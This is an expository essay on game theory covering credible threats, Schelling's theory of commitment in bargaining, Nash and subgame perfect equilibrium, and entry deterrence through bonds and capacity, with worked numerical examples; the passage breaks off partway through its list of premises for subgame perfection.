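# Credible threats, subgame perfection and the strategic value of commitment

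## Games played in sequence: the ideas the rest relies on

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Examples include two firms selling the same product and a buyer and a seller haggling over a house. Auguste Cournot worked out the case of two competing firms in the 1830s, but as Mäler recalled in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, scholars had no general method until game theory arrived. John von Neumann laid its mathematical foundations in 1928 and brought it to economists in a 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern. John Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, added the idea of equilibrium that most of the field still uses.

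In this theory, a commitment is an earlier step that removes some of a player's later options, or makes them less rewarding, so that the player later acts differently. For example, a firm might sign a contract to pay a heavy penalty if it ever cuts its price. Players who bind themselves sometimes do better than players who stay free. Working out when this happens, and when the other side should believe them, takes a small set of tools.

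Nash divided game theory into cooperative and non-cooperative games. In a cooperative game, as John Harsanyi explained in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. In a non-cooperative game they cannot, so a player can bind itself to a strategy only if the game includes a move for doing so. To study the penalty contract, an analyst adds signing it to the game as a move, with its own cost, and then asks whether a sensible player would make that move. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proposed the same treatment for negotiation, with each step of the bargaining as a move in a larger game.

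### The entry game

A game has players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes that ending. As long as nothing is random, only the order of each player's payoffs matters.

The entry game is a small, standard example. One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. A second firm, the entrant, either enters or stays out. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and then either accommodates it by sharing the market or fights it with a price war. The payoffs, with the entrant's listed first, are (0, 2) if the entrant stays out, (1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and (−1, −1) if it enters and the incumbent fights.

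Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the same game money payoffs. The market yields 300 at the monopoly price and nothing during a price war, two firms at peace split 100, and entering costs 10. The payoffs to the entrant and the incumbent are then (0, 300) if the entrant stays out, (40, 50) if it enters and the firms share the market, and (−10, 0) if it enters and they fight. Both firms rank these outcomes as before. Rasmusen also assumes that nobody expects the episode to happen again, which matters because an incumbent with other markets to protect would have to consider those too.

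Game theorists draw a game like this as a tree. The tree starts at a single point, where the entrant moves, and splits into two branches. The branch for staying out ends at (0, 2). The branch for entering leads to a second point, where the incumbent moves, and two more branches lead from there to (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

When the incumbent in this tree moves, it knows what the entrant has done, but players often have to move without such knowledge. Suppose the incumbent had to print its price list before finding out whether the entrant had entered the market. The tree would then need two decision points for the incumbent, one after each of the entrant's choices, and the incumbent could not tell them apart. Such a group of points is called an information set. The player knows that play has reached one of the points but not which, and so must choose the same action at all of them. If every information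 set contains just one point, the game has perfect information, as chess and the original entry game do.

The tree and the payoffs are also common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The entry game needs little of this assumption. The entrant has to know the incumbent's payoffs to predict its reply, but the incumbent needs to know only its own, because it moves last and sees what the entrant did. Other games require more. In *Strategic and extensive games*, Osborne (2005) gives an example in which keeping quiet is a good choice for player 1 only if player 2 keeps quiet too. Player 2 would do that only if it thought player 1 might choose a third action, which is a poor choice for player 1 whatever player 2 does. To rule out keeping quiet, player 1 has to believe that player 2 believes that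 player 1 is rational. Osborne's example concerns beliefs about rationality, but doubt about the payoffs would undermine the same reasoning.

### Strategies as complete plans

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every information set at which the player might have to move. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, explains that a player could give its strategy to an agent and leave the room, because the agent would know what to do whatever the other players did. The entrant has two strategies, "enter" and "stay out". The incumbent also has two, "accommodate if the entrant enters" and "fight if the entrant enters". Its strategy is one of these two even if the entrant stays out and the incumbent never moves. If the incumbent also had a choice to make after the entrant stayed out, say between raising its price and holding it, it would have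 four strategies, since it could combine either reply to entry with either reply to staying out.

The definition asks for more than a sensible planner would bother with. It requires an action even at points that the player's own earlier choices rule out. In one of Osborne's games player 1 can end play immediately or continue, and if it continues it may get a second turn. A strategy that ends play immediately must still include a choice for that second turn. (Osborne tells readers who think "strategy" is the wrong word for such a thing that they are right.)

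The extra detail is there because players decide what to do by considering what would happen otherwise. Rasmusen distinguishes the equilibrium path, which consists of the moves the players actually make, from the equilibrium, which also includes their replies to moves that are never made. A threat is a declared plan to harm the other side if it does not comply, where carrying out the plan would also harm the threatener. A successful threat is part of the equilibrium but not the equilibrium path, because it determines the outcome without being carried out.

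Complete plans also allow a simplification, which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces to von Neumann's work of 1928. If each player picks a full strategy at the outset, the whole tree folds into a table:

| | Incumbent: accommodate if entry | Incumbent: fight if entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant: enter | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Entrant: stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The bottom row has the same numbers twice because the incumbent's plan makes no difference when nobody enters.

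### Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as much as any other strategy would, given what the others are doing. Against "accommodate", the entrant's best response is to enter, for 1 rather than 0. Against "fight", it is to stay out, for 0 rather than −1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone; in other words, each strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, the strategies s\* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ that i could use instead,

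uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ\* stands for the strategies of everyone else. Nash's first statement of the idea, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), takes two pages. One list of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first is the best its player can do against the others' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a list that counters itself.

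Myerson argues that we should expect players to reach a Nash equilibrium because it is the only kind of complete prediction that they can all believe and still rationally fulfil. If a published forecast of everyone's behaviour were not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting differently. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) argues similarly that good advice to all the players must be a Nash equilibrium, but it does not follow that every Nash equilibrium is good advice.

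Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, which leave nothing to chance. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which players choose among actions with given probabilities. If each player shows heads half the time, both sides of the coin give each player an average payoff of zero, so neither can gain by changing. Because players compare average payoffs when strategies are mixed, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order.

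Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. His 1951 proof uses a rule that takes any list of mixed strategies, one for each player, and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would have done better against that list. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. That list is an equilibrium because no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

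### The equilibrium that rests on a threat

Two of the four cells in the table are Nash equilibria. At (enter, accommodate), the entrant would fall from 1 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would fall from 1 to −1 by fighting. At (stay out, fight), the entrant would fall from 0 to −1 by entering, and the incumbent would get 2 whether it planned to fight or accommodate. The other two cells are not equilibria because the entrant would do better by staying out at (enter, fight) and by entering at (stay out, accommodate).

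The second equilibrium is better for the incumbent, but it has a flaw. The entrant stays out because of how the incumbent would respond to entry. Once entry had happened, though, the incumbent would accommodate, because accommodating would give it 1 and the alternative would give it −1.

The pair is still a Nash equilibrium because Nash's definition compares payoffs from the whole game, holding the other player's strategy fixed. If the entrant stays out, the game ends before the incumbent's turn, so both of the incumbent's plans yield 2. The comparison between −1 and 1 has no effect because it belongs to a part of the tree that play does not reach. The entrant, in turn, stays out because the incumbent plans to fight.

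Even a small chance that the entrant comes in by mistake breaks the tie. If that chance is ε, planning to fight gives the incumbent 2(1 − ε) − ε, or 2 − 3ε, while planning to accommodate gives 2(1 − ε) + ε, or 2 − ε. Fighting is the worse plan for any ε above zero, so the equilibrium survives only because the definition takes ε to be exactly zero. Nash had noticed that some equilibria depend on ties. In one example in the 1951 paper, both players get 1 if both choose their first action, and otherwise both get 0. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, because neither player can do better than 0 by switching alone, but Nash marked it as unstable.

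Experience would not necessarily correct the entrant's belief. A common defence of Nash equilibrium is that people who play a game often enough learn what the others do. But as Osborne points out in the 2004 chapter, an entrant that always stays out never observes the incumbent's reply to entry, so it could believe indefinitely that entry would start a price war.

The entrant doesn't have to be certain of a fight to stay out. If it expects one with probability p, entering is worth an average of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, so it stays out whenever p is at least one half. With Rasmusen's profits the threshold is four in five, because the entrant's possible gain is larger relative to its possible loss. Each probability at or above the threshold gives another Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent's threat is never tested. Mäler calls such threats "empty". Reinhard Selten,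 who shared the 1994 prize with Nash and Harsanyi, earned his part of it largely for a stricter definition of equilibrium that rules them out.

However, (stay out, fight) makes sense if the incumbent has committed in advance to fighting, because the entrant would then stay out. Osborne notes that a table describes players who cannot revise their plans during the game, whereas a tree describes players who can.

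### Why an extra option can hurt

For someone deciding alone, more options never hurt. If a restaurant adds a dish to its menu, a diner can ignore it, so their best choice is at least as good as before. In games, by contrast, throwing away one's own options can be correct play, according to *The Paradox of Commitment* (2014), a post on a game theory blog.

In the entry game, the incumbent is better off without the option to accommodate, even though accommodating is its best choice once the entrant has arrived. If the incumbent can't accommodate, the entrant compares −1 from entering with 0 from staying out, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 2. If the incumbent can accommodate, the entrant foresees that it will and enters, and the incumbent gets 1. With Rasmusen's monetary payoffs, having the option costs the incumbent 250 of its 300.

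Having fewer options is not generally better. The forum post *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* tested this on games with random payoffs. When a player with many options faced an opponent with few, removing one of the player's options usually did not help the player and was much more likely to help the opponent. Random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real markets or disputes resemble the entry game, but the result is evidence against treating the incumbent's case as typical.

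Before the entrant decides, the incumbent would like to give up the option of accommodating, even though it would choose that option after entry. But it can't remove the option just by saying it will fight. Rasmusen considers an extra opening move in which the incumbent sends the entrant that message, and concludes that the entrant would ignore it because the incumbent could still accommodate and would still get a higher payoff from doing so.

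## Binding oneself: Schelling's account of commitment

To keep the entrant out, the incumbent has to change what it will want to do after entry, and the entrant has to see the change. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people do this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson notes that Harsanyi and Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

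The idea came to Schelling in graduate school. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled continually seeing the idea at work in those negotiations. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces the 1956 essay to bargaining over aid among allies, although many readers know Schelling as a theorist of nuclear deterrence.

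### The house and the bet

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept anything from just under $16,000 upwards. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, but neither can convincingly insist on one. If the buyer says he will stop at $17,000, the seller knows he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. If she holds out for a price above her minimum, he knows she would rather take less than lose the sale. They reach a deal when one of them concedes, expecting that the other will not. The advantage therefore goes to whoever visibly cannot concede, which is why Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

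The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000, though he would in fact pay more. Schelling's advice is to make the claim true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him. The seller would then believe him, but the buyer would gain nothing, since he would be paying $16,000 for a house worth $16,000 to him.

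An irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party works better. The buyer agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Before the bet, his gain from buying at a price p was 20,000 − p. The bet leaves that gain unchanged at prices up to $16,000 but reduces it to 15,000 − p at higher prices.

| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
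| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $16,001 | $3,999 | −$1,001 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 |

The buyer would now be more than $1,000 worse off paying any price above $16,000 than walking away. The seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house, so she sells. Unlike moving the business, the bet reduces the buyer's gain only at prices he does not intend to pay.

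The forfeit has to be large enough to wipe out the buyer's whole gain at any price above $16,000, which $4,000 would do. With a forfeit of $3,000, he would still rather pay $16,900 and lose the bet than go without the house, so the seller could hold out for nearly $17,000.

The tactic can also backfire. If the seller's true minimum is $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that would have benefited both of them. She might also refuse out of spite, which Schelling mentions but sets aside. Spite can't be dismissed, because Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, found that laboratory players exploited the chance to commit less than theory predicts.

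### What makes a commitment work

The buyer must not be able to cancel the bet. If he could, the seller would only have to refuse $16,000 and wait for him to do so.

The seller also has to know about the bet and understand it. Otherwise the buyer gives up his flexibility without gaining anything, and she may hold out for $18,000, which he can no longer sensibly pay, so both lose.

Timing matters too. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Bargaining becomes a race to speak first. If the two bargain by letter and their letters cross, there is no sale. If only some people treat the words as binding, and everyone knows who they are, those people have an advantage over the rest, because nobody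 believes that anyone else's offer is final.

Finally, the other side must still be able to prevent the bad outcome. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which is based on the fact that the parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves the last chance to the other driver, who has to give way if she sees what he has done. If she can't stop either, they crash. Likewise, after the buyer's bet, only the seller can decide whether there is a sale.

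Commitment does not require strength in the usual sense. In Schelling's example, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the threat is then easier to believe.

### Devices, and how they fail

People and governments have no simple device for committing themselves at will. Schelling thought this remarkable, and much of his essay surveys imperfect substitutes.

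The seller can get around the bet by paying the third party to cancel it. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which he won't do while the bet stands, so the third party's claim is worth nothing. The seller can offer a few hundred dollars and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party does better by accepting, and then the buyer's limit is $20,000 again. Contracts of this kind mostly move the negotiation to someone else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less inclined to give way. The buyer could choose a third party who is expensive to contact, or bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. Schelling also imagines firms that specialize in such contracts and depend for their business on a reputation for never renegotiating.

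A party can also bind itself by negotiating through an agent with fixed instructions. A company's buyer can point to the board's orders to pay no more than $16,000. If the directors cannot meet again for several months, the seller has nobody to persuade. American diplomats are in a similar position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and will not reconvene in time to change them. But the orders bind only while the people who gave them cannot be reached, and an agent whose pay depends more on getting a deal than on its terms has a reason to get around the orders.

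Reputation can also commit a negotiator to a demand. A union that deals with many employers can argue that giving way to one would weaken its position with all the others, while an employer with one plant and one union can't. This only works if outsiders can learn both the opening demand and the settlement. The employer can therefore press for secret talks, or replace part of the wage with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure, so that it is hard to tell how far the union retreated.

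Negotiators who publicly pledge to win certain terms put their own position at risk if they accept less. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that the firm can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The employer then faces a strike that the leaders have given up their power to prevent. Governments sometimes stir up public opinion before international talks for the same reason. Neither side can be sure how firm such a commitment is, and if it exceeds what the other side can concede, the talks break down.

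A negotiator can commit more convincingly to a principle than to a number. Schelling doubts that anyone could commit convincingly to a wage of $2.07½, because the other side would ask why not $2.02¼. A commitment to "profit sharing" or "cost-of-living increases" that happens to produce $2.07½ is easier to hold, especially for someone who has kept to the principle before and would discredit it by giving in. The opponent can respond by arguing about what the principle means. If "productivity" has several meanings, the people watching can't tell whether the negotiator kept the commitment, so it no longer binds. A negotiator who has decided to concede can use the same ambiguity as an excuse.

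### Defences

Those who expect someone to use a commitment against them can try to undo it, as the seller does when she pays for the buyer's release, or they can act earlier. The most reliable defence is to have already done, or committed to doing, whatever the other side wants to prevent. Schelling describes police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that cannot be erased. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give way. Time locks on bank vaults protect the staff in the same way.

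Being unreachable works because a demand has no effect until it arrives. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. A government can send negotiators authorized to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, so that the other side cannot bring in a threat about another product. Seeming too stubborn or too ignorant to respond may also discourage a threat, but if the other side commits to one anyway, both lose.

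All of these must be in place before the other side commits. Being out of town when the messenger arrives does not help if the sender can no longer back down.

The power to commit can be a weakness, because an opponent can demand that a player use it. Schelling uses this point to argue for the mandatory secret ballot. Voters who could prove how they voted could sell their votes, but others could also force them to vote a certain way. Because a secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, threatening them is useless.

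### Commitment as a move in the game

Game theorists model the opening move by which a player binds itself in two main ways.

In the simpler one, the player deletes some of its own actions. If Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i, the player first chooses a smaller set Cᵢ from Aᵢ and must later choose an action from Cᵢ. Miettinen (2022) defines pre-commitment this way in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*. Cᵢ can contain more than one action. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) describes models in which players could commit to a single action but choose to keep several, because this lets them credibly threaten anyone who departs from the expected play.

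The other way to commit is to leave every action available and change the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observes that a commitment usually means visibly and irreversibly lowering some of one's own payoffs. Player i chooses a penalty fᵢ for each outcome, and the player's payoff there becomes uᵢ − fᵢ. Deleting an action is the extreme case, with a penalty so large that the player would never choose that action. Smaller penalties represent commitments the player may break, like the $3,000 bet.

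*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives a recent version. Each player publicly commits to give up certain amounts at certain outcomes, up to a fixed limit. The player can either pay these amounts to another player or burn them so that nobody benefits. As with the bet, a recipient might agree to waive a payment, but a burned payment has no recipient to bribe.

Raising a player's payoffs can hurt it, just as lowering them can help, because the other player responds to the change. In an example from *Game Manipulators* (2023), an outsider lets one of two players choose between paying a fee of 3 and receiving a gift of 2 whenever it plays a certain action. If the player refuses to pay, the gift makes that action its best choice, the other player adjusts, and the first player ends up with 6. Paying the fee leaves it with 7, so it pays, although it would have had 10 without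 the offer.

### A bond in the entry game

The incumbent can make its threat to fight credible, which its announcement alone could not do, by posting a bond of size b before the entrant decides. It forfeits the bond if it accommodates. The payoffs are as follows, with the entrant's first.

| | Without a bond | With a bond |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 − b |
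| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

After entry, the incumbent gets 1 − b from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it prefers to fight if b > 2. The entrant can foresee this and stays out, so the incumbent gets 2 instead of 1 and never forfeits the bond. Posting the bond is worthwhile as long as the fees and trouble come to less than 1. With Rasmusen's money payoffs, accommodating yields 50 and fighting yields nothing, so a bond just above 50 protects a profit of 300.

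A bond that is too small leaves the incumbent worse off than having no bond. If b is 1.5, accommodating gives the incumbent −0.5, which is still better than the −1 from fighting, so the entrant comes in and the incumbent loses the bond. If the bond is large enough but the entrant doesn't know about it, the entrant comes in expecting to share the market, the incumbent fights, and both firms end up with −1.

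Even a visible bond is risky for the incumbent if the entrant might enter by mistake. If this happens with probability ε, an incumbent bound to fight has an expected payoff of 2 − 3ε, as before, compared with 1 without the bond. Ignoring the cost of posting it, the bond benefits the incumbent only if ε is below one third.

Renegotiation is a more serious problem, and it also undermines the house bet. Once the entrant is in, a price war gives the incumbent −1 and the holder of the bond nothing. Both are better off if the holder releases the incumbent for a fee between 0 and 2. An entrant that expects this will enter. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied an incumbent that signs a contract with its workers to deter entry, and found that the contract does not deter entry if both parties have the same information and can renegotiate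 after entry. Private information on one side can restore some of the deterrent effect because it hinders renegotiation.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, found that a contract with a third party can also stay in force because the third party cannot see what the rival did. In their bargaining example, one player makes a stingy or a generous offer and the other accepts or rejects it. The responder has signed a contract to pay the third party more after accepting than after rejecting, by just enough that rejecting a stingy offer is no worse than accepting it. If a stingy offer arrives, the responder would like to renegotiate and accept. But the third party can't tell which offer came. After a generous one, the responder would accept and pay the full amount anyway, so a third party who believes the offer was generous refuses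 to take less. The proposer, expecting a stingy offer to fail, makes a generous one. But in another of their examples, where two players want to coordinate but disagree about where, renegotiation removes the contract's effect even though the third party still cannot see the rival's move.

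## Subgame perfection: which threats survive

A bond or a bet works by changing what a player will later want to do. To tell when a player needs one, we need an exact test of whether a threat is credible. A threat or promise is credible if its maker would have an incentive to carry it out when the time came. Schelling had the idea of a threat that nobody should believe, but Kamiński notes that it was hard to formalize. Reinhard Selten developed the definition economists now use while trying to solve a pricing problem.

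### Selten's oligopoly model

In a two-part article of 1965, Selten analysed a market with a few sellers and "demand inertia", meaning that customers are slow to leave an expensive seller for a cheaper one. A firm that raises its price earns more now but has fewer customers later. The firms set prices in each of a fixed number of periods. Selten found an equilibrium by working out what the firms would do in the last period, then in the one before, and so on back to the first.

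He then noticed that the game had many other Nash equilibria. In a game like this, firms may keep prices high because each plans to answer any price cut with a ruinous price war, even if none would want the war once a rival had cut its price. Selten needed a reason to keep the equilibrium he had found and discard the rest. He required the players' plans to make sense from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. This requirement, subgame perfection, became better known than the model. In a remark reproduced by the online library Econlib, Selten said he had not suspected that people would quote the article "almost exclusively for the definition of subgame perfectness".

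In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) describe his insight as being that each player's irrational expectations can make the other player look rational. The pair (stay out, fight) in the entry game is an example.

### The definition

A subgame is a part of the tree that could be played as a game in its own right. It starts at a single decision point x and includes everything that can happen after x. The player who moves at x must know that play has reached x. No later information set may contain both points that follow x and points that don't, because a player there would not know whether play was in the subgame. The whole game is also a subgame of itself.

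The entry game has two subgames: the whole game, and the part that starts when the incumbent responds to entry. If the incumbent had to print its price list before finding out whether the entrant had come in, the whole game would be the only subgame.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In symbols, the strategies s\* are subgame perfect if

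uᵢ(s\* | x) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\* | x)

for every player i, every strategy sᵢ that i could use instead, and every point x at which a subgame starts. Here uᵢ( · | x) is player i's payoff when play begins at x. Nash's own condition is the special case in which x is the start of the tree.

The pair (stay out, fight) fails this test. In the subgame after entry, only the incumbent has a move left, and it gets −1 from fighting but 1 from accommodating. The equilibria in which the incumbent fights with some probability fail for the same reason, so only (enter, accommodate) passes.

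Gul (1997) gives a domestic version in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*. A boy has taken his younger brother's toy. If either boy complains, their parents will take away all the toys and send both to their room, which is the worst outcome for each. The younger boy threatens to complain unless he gets the toy back. The older one works out that complaining would only make his brother worse off, so he keeps the toy.

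Selten at first called such equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he called that use of the word premature and renamed them "subgame perfect", because he had found games that needed a stricter test, which assumes a small chance that players make mistakes.

### Backward induction

In a finite game with perfect information, a simple procedure finds the subgame perfect equilibria:

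1. Find the decision points that lead only to endings.
2. At each one, mark the action that gives the player who moves there the highest payoff, and replace the point with the payoffs that result.
3. Repeat on the shortened tree until you reach the start.

The marked actions, including those at points that play will not reach, make up the equilibrium strategies. If no player is ever indifferent between two endings, there is exactly one such equilibrium. If there is a tie, the analyst has to follow each way of breaking it separately. Van Damme traces the procedure to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1912, and notes that it is impossible to carry out in chess because the tree is too large. The same method works when players move simultaneously at some stage, except that the analyst then replaces each final subgame with the payoffs from one of its Nash equilibria.

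In the entry game, the procedure takes two steps. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant therefore gets 1 if it enters and 0 if it stays out, so it enters.

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 in whole dollars, and the other either accepts or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Each of the eleven possible offers starts a subgame in which only the responder moves. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of $1 or more and is indifferent between accepting and refusing zero. Leaving randomization aside, this gives two subgame perfect equilibria. The proposer offers $1 if the responder would refuse zero, and nothing if the responder would accept it.

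Nash equilibrium allows far more. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below $6. The proposer's best reply is to offer $6, and the responder can't improve on that. The same construction supports every split from $0 to $10. But a responder offered $5 would have to throw away $5 to carry out the threat, so backward induction removes it. (Real people often refuse low offers, which suggests that they care about more than the money.)

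If the players can divide the money as finely as they like, only the equilibrium with an offer of zero remains. If the responder refused zero, the proposer would want to offer the smallest amount above zero, and there isn't one. So the responder is certain to accept zero, despite being indifferent between accepting and refusing. Many such models have this feature, which according to Rasmusen causes newcomers great distress.

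The one-deviation principle makes it easier to check whether a proposed equilibrium is subgame perfect. In a finite game with perfect information, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, at any decision point, by changing its action there and then returning to its original strategy. A player with ten yes-or-no decision points has 1,024 strategies, but checking the player's proposed strategy takes only ten comparisons.

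To see why it holds, suppose that no single change raises the player's payoff but some longer series of changes does. From the last point where the new plan differs from the original strategy, the plan contains only one change, so the player can undo that change without losing anything. The same is then true of the last remaining change, and so on until the player is back at the original strategy. Since none of these steps lowered the player's payoff, the series of changes can't have raised it.

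The argument relies on there being a last change to the player's plan, so the principle can fail in games that never end. For example, a player might get 1 for continuing forever and 0 for stopping at any point. If the player plans to stop at every opportunity, continuing just once gains nothing, but continuing forever would gain 1. The principle does hold in endless games if players discount later payoffs, so that the distant future hardly matters today.

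### Drawing the commitment in the tree

Subgame perfection rules out the incumbent's threat to fight if the incumbent has only announced it, but the threat survives if the incumbent has bound itself to fight. The analyst has to include that commitment as a move in the game.

Suppose the incumbent first decides whether to post a bond of 3, which it forfeits if it accommodates. The tree now has five subgames: the whole game, two that start at the entrant's decision (with and without the bond), and two that start at the incumbent's reply to entry (with and without the bond). The bond would make the incumbent fight entry, so the entrant stays out if it sees the bond and enters if it doesn't. As long as posting the bond costs less than 1, the incumbent posts it, and "fight if the entrant enters" is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

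An analyst could instead keep the original tree and allow equilibria that are not subgame perfect, on the grounds that players can sometimes commit. Rasmusen advises against this. That approach treats every player as able to commit to everything, whereas modeling commitment as an explicit move lets the analyst specify who can commit to what, and when.

His example of a nuisance lawsuit shows how an ordinary payment can serve as the commitment. Suppose that filing a suit costs the plaintiff $1,000. A trial would cost the plaintiff another $10,000 and the defendant $12,000, and the plaintiff expects to win only $4,000. Just before trial, the plaintiff would rather drop the suit than spend $10,000 for an expected $4,000. The defendant knows this and refuses to settle, so the plaintiff never files. The defendant's higher legal costs make no difference, because the plaintiff's own costs make the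 threat of a trial not credible.

Now suppose the plaintiff pays the lawyer the $10,000 in advance, with no refund. Going to trial then costs the plaintiff nothing more and brings in $4,000 on average, so the plaintiff would go. The defendant stands to lose $16,000 at trial and accepts any demand up to that amount. If the plaintiff can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it gets $16,000 and keeps $5,000 after costs.

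The defendant can respond by paying its own lawyers in advance, which may be one reason large companies keep lawyers on salary. It would then settle for no more than $4,000, too little to make the suit worth bringing. But paying in advance costs $12,000 whether or not anyone sues. If bargaining would have produced a settlement of $10,000, halfway between the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the defendant would pay, the defendant does better not to pay in advance.

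### Capacity as a threat

Gul recalls that before Selten, economists thought incumbents deterred entry by keeping their prices low. They did not ask why an entrant should expect the price to stay low after entry. A firm can change a price quickly but can undo a factory less easily. Selten's Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (1994), gives the example of a capacity decision that takes two years to come into effect and a price decision that takes one day. He argued that this difference is a good reason to treat capacity as fixed when firms set prices, as in models where firms choose capacity first and then prices.

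In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence modeled an incumbent that builds more capacity than it needs and threatens to use all of it if a rival enters. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit asked how much the incumbent would actually want to produce once the rival had entered.

Suppose, for example, that the price is 120 minus the firms' total output. Each unit of capacity costs 30 to build, and producing within capacity costs nothing more. The entrant also pays a fixed cost to enter, and after entry both firms choose their outputs at the same time. If the incumbent produces q, the entrant's best output is (90 − q)/2, and its profit before the fixed cost is the square of that output.

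Suppose first that the fixed cost is 100. Under Spence's assumption, the incumbent can keep the entrant out with a capacity of just over 70. Against an output of 70, the entrant would produce 10 and earn 100, just enough to cover its fixed cost. With no rival in the market, the incumbent would sell only 60 units, so it keeps at least 10 units of capacity idle as a threat.

Dixit's calculation shows why this fails. If the entrant produced 10, the incumbent would take in 2,800 by producing 70 but 3,025 by producing 55, so it would cut back. The entrant, foreseeing this, would produce more than 10. The only outputs that are best replies to each other are 50 for the incumbent and 20 for the entrant. The entrant then earns 400, or 300 after its fixed cost, so it enters. Capacity beyond 50 does not deter entry, because the incumbent would not use it after entry.

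Capacity can still deter entry if the entrant's fixed cost is higher, say 450. A monopolist facing no threat of entry would build 45 units, and an entrant facing those 45 would make a profit of about 56. If the incumbent builds 48 instead, the entrant's best output is 21, which earns 441 before the fixed cost and so loses 9. The threat to produce 48 is credible because the incumbent's best reply to 21 would be 49.5 if it had the capacity. The entrant stays out, and the incumbent makes 2,016, almost as much as the 2,025 of an unthreatened monopolist and about twice what it would make after building 45 and sharing the market.

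The extra capacity deters entry because its cost is sunk. Once the incumbent has paid for a unit, using it costs nothing, whereas building another would cost 30. If the incumbent could sell unwanted capacity back at full price, each unit it used would cost it 30 in lost resale value. It would then produce only 30 units after entry, however much capacity it had built, and the entrant would come in.

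In this example the incumbent never builds capacity that it leaves idle, which was also Dixit's conclusion. This result depends on the shape of demand. In *Holding Idle Capacity to Deter Entry*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) found that Spence's idle capacity can be a credible threat if the incumbent's best response to a rival's higher output is to produce more itself.

### The argument for subgame perfection

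Dixit's entrant predicts the incumbent's output by asking what would then be best for the incumbent. The general case for reasoning like this rests on three premises:

1. Every player will act rationally at every decision point, including points that nobody expects to reach.
2. This is common knowledge, and it stays so whatever happens during play.
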